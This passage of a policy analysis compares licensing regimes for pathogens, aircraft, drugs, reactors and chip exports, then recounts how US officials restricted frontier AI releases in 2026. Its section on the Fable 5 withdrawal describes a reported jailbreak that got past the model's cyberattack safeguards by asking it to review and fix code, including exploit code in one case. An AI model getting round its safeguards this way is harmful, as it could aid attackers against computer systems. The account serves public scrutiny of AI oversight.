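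These controls have made research more expensive. Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. Each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research funding after the laws as before, though research did not become concentrated in a few institutions.

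### Aircraft: exact rules and the manufacturer's own inspectors

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. It submits drawings, safety analyses and test results to show that the aircraft meets the airworthiness rules. Many of these rules are exact. For example, a full cabin must be able to evacuate within 90 seconds using half the exits. The rules in force on the day of application normally apply throughout, so a manufacturer can design to them without worrying that they will change later. This is the kind of commitment Kydland and Prescott argued for. An application for a large airliner lapses after five years, but the FAA has no deadline. If a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A manufacturer that is refused a certificate can ask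 for an exemption or go to a federal appeals court.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every calculation, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this during the development of the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

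Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's early design let MCAS move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training did not.

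The House transportation committee's final report, also from 2020, blamed concealment by Boeing, weak oversight by the FAA and conflicts of interest among the delegated employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of those employees had reported undue pressure. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some delegated employees knew about this, but nobody told the FAA. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the agency about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

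A panel appointed by the transportation secretary was much less critical. It found the delegation system sound and doubted that the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had certified it as a new aircraft instead of an update to a 1960s design. The disagreement is partly about whether the crashes came from delegation itself or from a company that hid information. But the FAA and Boeing both maintained that the MAX had met the rules, so more diligent checking against the same rules might not have caught the problem.

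Since December 2020, the FAA has had to approve the delegated employees individually, and the law forbids their managers to interfere with them. In September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for some individual aircraft every other week, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the weeks between. This alternation resembles the random audits that the Gujarat study suggested, since the agency can compare its own inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff.

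### Drugs: a standard with a timetable

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has had to provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long expected two convincing trials, but a 1997 law lets it accept one with confirmatory evidence. "Substantial evidence" is a standard, but decades of guidance and published decisions have settled much of what it means, as Kaplow's analysis would predict.

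The company submits full reports of its studies, including the unfavourable ones, and usually data on individual patients, so FDA statisticians can redo the analysis. It also pays a fee, about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 for an application with clinical data. In return, the FDA aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications for new kinds of drug within ten months of accepting them, and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. If the FDA refuses an application, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can resubmit, appeal to more senior officials, ask for a hearing, and finally go to a federal appeals court. In 2025, the FDA began publishing these letters in bulk, which lets other companies learn from them.

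Congress introduced the fees and deadlines in 1992 because reviews were slow. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that later left the market for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1 per cent of those approved in the eight years before the change to 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after.

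Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at about 56,000 years at most, even if the new system is blamed for all the harm from drugs submitted under it and later withdrawn. The agency apparently did much more good once it had more staff and a timetable, while its standard of evidence stayed much the same.

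However, the deadlines also caused bunching, as purchasing thresholds do. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals piled up in the last weeks before a deadline, and that drugs approved in the last two months were more likely to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA officials replied that the data contained errors and that the link to withdrawals was not statistically significant after correction. With newer data, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications may take longest to review, which would explain part of the pattern.

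For difficult cases the FDA often consults a committee of outside experts, who vote in public but cannot bind it. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the agency went against 22 per cent of such votes between 2008 and 2015, and was usually stricter than the committee when it did. In its best-known disagreement, over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA was more lenient. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers said that a single positive trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA approved it the next June on the different ground that it reduced a protein in the brain, an effect that might predict a benefit. Three advisers resigned, and a congressional investigation found irregular contacts between the agency and the manufacturer, Biogen, which discontinued the drug in 2024. The committee's public vote made it much easier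 for outsiders to see that the approval was unusual.

### Reactors: "adequate protection" at an hourly rate

The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to find that a reactor will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Neither the act nor the NRC defines this phrase with a single number. A 1986 policy set a goal that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a person's risk of dying in an accident, but this goal is not the legal test. The NRC applies the standard through thousands of pages of technical rules and guidance, mostly written for large water-cooled reactors, so a developer with a different design has to argue about which ones apply.

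The developer submits a safety analysis and an environmental report. NRC staff review them, an independent expert committee gives advice, and the commission's members, at most five, make or oversee the final decision. People who live nearby can ask for a hearing before a licensing board, but they can go on to a federal appeals court only if they joined the agency's proceeding. The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that Texas could not sue over a nuclear waste licence because it had not been a party to the proceeding.

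Reviews are long, and the developer pays for them by the hour. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent more than $500 million developing its first design and preparing an application of about 12,000 pages. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC formally certified the design in January 2023. By then NuScale wanted to build a more powerful version, which the NRC approved in May 2025 after a review of less than two years.

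The commission has also been too lenient. In late 2001, staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but then agreed to let it run until February. The "adequate protection" standard was loose enough to support either decision. Workers later found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay, though the commission's chairman disputed this.

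Recent reforms mostly aim at speed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to ensure that its work does not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It cut the hourly rate the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors from $318 to $148, and set a 25-month limit for deciding on certain new reactors of familiar design next to existing ones. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to rewrite its rules. A month later he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without stating a cause. A commissioner who can be dismissed without a stated cause is more accountable to the president, and so has less protection when a president wants a reactor approved.

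Reviews had already begun to speed up. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff finished the safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, about 18 months after accepting the application. If the FDA's experience is a guide, fixed deadlines will speed up many decisions that were needlessly slow but cause some others to be rushed.

### Chip exports: exact limits and open-ended decisions

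The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of advanced AI chips. The applicant describes the chip, the buyer and the intended use, and BIS consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The agencies are supposed to settle each application or send it to the president within 90 days. If BIS intends to refuse, it gives the applicant its reasons and 20 days to respond. A refused applicant can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but ordinary court review is not available.

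Whether a chip needs an export licence depends on numerical criteria. If it does, officials review the application under the policy for that chip and destination. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way.

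In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure of its speed adjusted for numerical precision, must be below 21,000. A company's shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers. An independent US laboratory must test samples, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

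An applicant who meets every condition is entitled only to a case-by-case decision, under a policy that the rule itself describes as "discretionary". The criteria therefore constrain the applicant much more than they constrain the gatekeeper. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, but billions of dollars can depend on one of them, so applicants would benefit greatly from knowing which factors matter.

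The government also has a financial reason to approve chip exports. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in exchange for a 25 per cent tariff, according to Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. This is milder than ordinary rent extraction because the money would go to the Treasury rather than to an official, but the payment does not affect whether the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands.

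### Letters that bind one company

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single firm by sending it what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, a senior official, or someone that official designates, privately informs the company of an unacceptable risk, and the company then needs permission for the transactions the letter describes. The official can give notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days.

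Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay within the export limits that the United States set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, because the H20 might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. The restriction also covered a chip made by AMD, which said it would apply for licences but had no assurance of getting them. Three months later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20.

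A letter can stop a dangerous shipment within days, whereas even an urgent regulation takes weeks to write. A letter also lets officials act on intelligence they cannot publish. But a company that has relied on a published limit can suddenly lose billions of dollars, and a rival or a member of Congress may not know the letter exists. One way to limit the secrecy while keeping the speed would be to let such letters expire after a few months unless BIS turned them into a public rule.

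### Renting chips instead of buying them

Export law used to let a Chinese company that could not buy a chip rent one in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (roughly 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre switches to such customers later. Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand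 now need licences too, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

Unlike the old supercomputer limit, this one adds up the chips in "linked" data centres. A Chinese customer could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected centres. The customer would struggle to train one large model that way, but could run ten copies of a model that was already trained.

BIS put the rule into force without consulting the public first and is taking comments until January. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Companies had relied on BIS's published advice for years, so treating those arrangements as unlawful would repeat King Rex's mistake of applying rules to past conduct.

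### What the Nvidia scandal shows about discretion

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

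Huang told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people further down the supply chain were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given the former executive confidential information. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The government is investigating Megaspeed but had announced no charges by 1 December (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026).

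The government's slowness to act against Megaspeed is relevant to how chip licensing works. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies to which exports need a special licence. In late November it added Megaspeed and six other companies, with a presumption that licence applications would be denied. The notice cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any diversion occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

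Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that his department, the Pentagon, the State Department and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months". He added, "But Commerce has the pen" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action in May, August and November, and that Lutnick had stalled each time. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, and the department says it acted "strictly by the book".

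The delay is therefore well documented, but the reasons for it are not. Lutnick reportedly warned that the curbs would start a trade war with China, a policy argument an honest official could make. Nvidia had lobbied hard to sell more chips there, but no payment to an official is on record. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, this evidence justifies investigating capture but falls well short of proving it.

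The case also shows that the usual protections do not cover officials' discretion to do nothing. On paper, a committee of several departments decides who joins the Entity List and can add a company by majority vote. Of the four bodies Bessent named, State and Defense have seats, Treasury sits only where appropriate, and the trade representative has none, so his statement does not prove that a majority wanted to act. But the committee had no deadline to vote, and Commerce did not have to explain its inaction to anyone outside the government. An exporter who is refused a licence gets reasons and can appeal, while people who think the controls are too loose have to hope for a congressional hearing. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear on 17 December.

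Although Commerce had the formal authority, the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited", which suggests that the scandal affected its timing more than its content.

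### The five systems compared

| System | How tightly the criteria bind | How answerable the decision-maker is |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Tightly: a list of agents and fixed grounds for refusing people, with some judgement about suspects and suitability | Fairly: written appeal and court review, sometimes on secret evidence |
| Aircraft | Tightly for familiar features, loosely for new ones | Fairly for refusals; weakly for approvals by the maker's own staff |
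| Drugs | Moderately: a broad standard, with long guidance and many precedents | Strongly: written reasons, public votes, review targets, hearings and courts |
| Reactors | Loosely at the top, tightly in the technical detail | Strongly: public hearings and courts, but less independence from the president since 2025 |
| Chip exports | Tightly on who needs a licence, loosely on who gets one | Weakly: an appeal within the same bureau, and Congress after the event |

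The table does not show that, in most of these systems, an applicant can challenge a refusal far more easily than anyone else can challenge an approval. Only the reactor system routinely offers a hearing to the people a wrong approval would harm, and it is also the one developers most often call slow.

### What would work for technology that changes quickly and can be copied

The FDA's practice of redoing the applicant's analysis would suit AI models well. A drug trial takes years to repeat, but an agency with access to a model could rerun many safety tests within days. The agency would also rely less on the developer's account. Such reliance was the FAA's weakness in certifying the Boeing 737 MAX.

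Review times from these fields would not work for AI. NuScale's first design was out of date by the time it was certified, and a frontier model would be too after a ten-month review. An AI review would have to finish within weeks, which would leave little time for hearings before a decision and make hurried approvals more likely. The agency would need to settle its methods before any application arrived, as the FAA does with its published rules.

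Gatekeepers for AI would also need a rule about changes made after approval. Boeing made MCAS four times as powerful after first describing it, and developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after its safety tests. An approval should therefore state which changes would invalidate it. Under the pathogen programme, for example, a registered laboratory must amend its registration before it takes on a new agent.

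Lists can keep up if officials are allowed to change them quickly. In 2021, health officials added certain laboratory-made hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses to the select agent list with immediate effect and took comments afterwards. A list of dangerous AI abilities could work the same way, but a list of named models would miss every new model.

Recalls transfer least well to AI model weights. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, which it could do because airlines knew where every aircraft was. Nobody has such a record for downloaded weights. Background checks have the same limit, because they control who first receives the weights, not who copies them later. Chips are physical objects that can't be copied this way, yet their maker believes smugglers are still getting them into China.

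## The US government's control over frontier AI releases in 2026

The United States has no formal licensing system for AI models, but in June 2026 officials made one developer withdraw two models and persuaded another to offer its newest model only to approved customers. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing such models but gave officials no power to refuse a release.

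### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June, President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability matters, so the order doesn't cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is poor at breaking into computers.

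The framework is voluntary. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners, who get it before the public does. The order sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order never defines a trusted partner and that, because the benchmark is classified, developers should expect to have to ask the government whether their models are covered. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the EU's public criteria.

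The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops officials from using that section to impose such requirements, but it does not bar them under other laws, although a White House official later cited it as a general bar. Another clause preserves any powers agencies have under those laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a security firm left off the list of trusted partners cannot rely on it in court.

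Trump adviser David Sacks denied that the order created an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*. He said that shortening the review from 90 days to 30 would let companies take part without delaying their releases. That could work if officials test a model while its developer is still preparing the launch. The law firm Skadden wrote in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) that the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial oversight. Ten days after the order, officials used a different law to intervene much more forcefully.

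### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Officials had told Anthropic that the release would be the order's first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. But the benchmark and framework were not due for another seven weeks.

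A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic says it had explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called officials. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and the agency replied that the safeguards could be stripped away, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a WIRED story.

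On Friday 12 June, according to Axios' source at Anthropic, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reported that the letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, and explained how to apply for a licence but not why the restrictions were necessary.

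The ban applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

This was an "is informed" letter, the kind that had stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Such letters usually concern specific buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and it is unclear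 why that would justify cutting off users such as a hospital engineer in Toronto.

Mayer Brown adds that the department had never before claimed control over a model, as opposed to its weights or source code. The letter also contradicted the department's long-standing advice that remote use is not an export. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive (The Next Web (2026)). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under export law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The department lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

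### What the jailbreak proved

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. A demonstration the company saw had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

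Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026).

The two sides may have been answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison suggests that the researchers extracted only harmless output, while the NSA was asked whether the safeguards could fail. A safeguard that is bypassed has failed even if the output is harmless. Anthropic replies that it deliberately made Fable refuse many harmless requests, so getting past those refusals alone does not give access to the model's dangerous abilities.

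Testers could check this by trying the technique on 100 dangerous tasks and counting how many it unlocks. The NSA may have done so, but it has not published its assessment, so outsiders must rely mostly on the account of the developer, Anthropic. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

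### The administration's account of Anthropic's conduct

Officials said Anthropic's behaviour had forced them to act. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused (Fortune (2026)). A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had been reckless and had not taken the request seriously. Another said the company had claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

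Sources close to Anthropic deny most of this. They told Fox Business that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything but received no details of the problem. No public record shows who is right.

A gatekeeper can reasonably consider a developer's willingness to fix faults, especially when the model is already in use. But that willingness is separate from how dangerous the model is. If officials were judging Anthropic's attitude, the company needed to know what they expected it to do, and it would have struggled even to identify the fault within 90 minutes.

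The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its designation as a supply chain risk, so some people suspected that officials had singled the company out. Sacks denied any connection. Officials soon asked OpenAI to limit a model too, which is evidence against the suspicion. However, OpenAI received a request before its model's release, while Anthropic received an order after Fable's. The different treatment could be justified, since Fable was already public and had a reported flaw.

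### What Anthropic agreed to

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report, which Anthropic considered minor, more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

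According to DW, Lutnick wrote in his letter that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including looking for and addressing security problems. Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued earlier work with the government. It promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, dedicated staff, and computing power for government testing.

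Most of these are plausible safety measures. But because no published rule sets out what a developer must offer, outsiders can't tell which were conditions for release and which were voluntary. The next developer might have to offer more or less computing power, and either demand would be hard to challenge.

Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Eight days later, the White House denied that it approved any models.

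### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the government since before Anthropic's models went offline. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

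The preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said the company had agreed because this was the quickest route to a wider release. The company objected to making the process permanent, arguing that this would keep the best tools from network defenders and others.

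OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on one hacking benchmark as Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while generating roughly a third as much text. It also reported that the model found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its own "Critical" threshold. The government did not say whether it agreed, or whether that threshold mattered to its decision.

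CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Caputo and Curi that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly two days later. A White House official disputed the source's account, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

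Altman then said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not describe them. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly because the company now understood the process (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

OpenAI had learned from its own case what officials wanted, but a developer submitting its first frontier model would have to find out for itself and might lose weeks doing so.

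### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also kept the testing metrics secret (Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

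Groups on both the left and the right called for publication. According to Stan, developers of open-source models had mostly been left out of the preview that large companies received. These developers arguably have the most need to know the threshold, because they cannot recall their weights if officials object after a release.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The government handed over 132 pages within weeks, but they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). At the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to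 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

It therefore remained unclear which models the framework covers. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that it is not publicly known whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, allies could be unable to test an American model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, had helped test Fable's safeguards.

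### The September accord

On 29 September, the administration added another set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

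The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the deadline for the standards they might be expected to apply. Even so, an auditor inside a company could find weaknesses that a 30-day test of one model would miss, such as poor protection of model weights. The results will depend on who chooses the auditors, who reads their reports and what happens when they find a problem.

The accord makes developers, but not officials, more accountable, at least on paper. An auditor might establish whether OpenAI followed its own safety procedures, but not whether the government had a good reason to approve one of OpenAI's customers and reject another.

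### What the public could check

The table sets out how much of each government decision was public. "Unknown" means that no public account supplies the answer.

| Decision | Criterion | Evidence | Reasons | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June: licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unknown | Anthropic's account of a jailbreak; NSA assessment unpublished | None in the letter beyond legal powers; officials later described a security flaw | Licence application; a few kinds of court claim |
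| 26 June: exemption for some Mythos 5 users | "Trusted partners", with no published test | Unknown | They run or defend critical infrastructure | Unknown for organisations left out |
| 30 June: controls lifted | Unknown | Anthropic's test results and its report of CAISI's view | New safeguards and commitments | Unknown for anyone who objected |
| June: request to limit GPT-5.6 | "Mythos-like" capability, undefined | OpenAI's own tests | Security concerns | None known; officially a request |
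| July: GPT-5.6 cleared | Unknown | CAISI tests unpublished | None, since the White House denied giving approval | None known |
| August: framework completed | Secret | Secret | Unknown | Unknown |

The decisions on GPT-5.6 are the hardest to challenge because the government denies having made them. A security firm that could not join the preview had no refusal to contest in court. OpenAI could say it had acted at the government's request, and the government could say OpenAI had made the choice.

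### Whether voluntary review amounts to licensing

A person familiar with the Fable decision told Axios that it had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. An administration official also told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

The argument that this is licensing depends on what happens to a developer that refuses the government's requests. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the directive, but it was already cooperating beforehand, so the threat may have changed its behaviour less than the timing suggests. No developer has yet released a model at this level against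 the government's wishes, so the consequences of doing so are unknown.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects that nobody knows what the requirements are. The large developers that have read the framework may know more than they did in June, but they cannot tell everyone else. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, claims that the arrangement is worse than formal approval. The comparison with the FDA gives some support to this claim, because the FDA gives a refused drug company written reasons and a chance to appeal, whereas Anthropic got a phone call and a letter that did not explain the threat.

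But formal approval has drawbacks that Cato's comparison can obscure. A statute would probably apply to every developer above some threshold, including ones officials now ignore, and would be hard to repeal if it turned out badly. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview began, and only urgent export decisions are routinely that fast among the older licensing systems.

Many critics of the secrecy still want the government to test models. On the day it took its models offline, Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly recommends that decisions rest on verifiable evidence instead of faith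 in institutions.

There are good reasons to make testing mandatory. A voluntary scheme is least likely to include the developers that most need checking, and officials who cannot require cooperation will be tempted to threaten companies with unrelated powers. But if Congress made the current process mandatory without publishing the criteria, it would increase officials' power over developers without giving developers any more protection.

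The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Its main worry is that an administration could abuse the present arrangement, for example by secretly making the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election, or holding back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested.

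Both cases are hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would find them difficult to detect. Reports in July said that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 per cent stake in the company, and Altman replied that they contained "a lot of inaccuracies". Nothing links such a proposal to the release of GPT-5.6. But when officials publish neither their criteria nor their reasons, they have no good way to prove that a release did not depend on a favour.

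### Whether speed required so much discretion

Officials needed to act quickly on 12 June because they had heard the night before that a publicly available model might help attackers break into computers. They could not wait for a regulation. If the NSA was right about the safeguards, each day of delay gave attackers another day to use the model.

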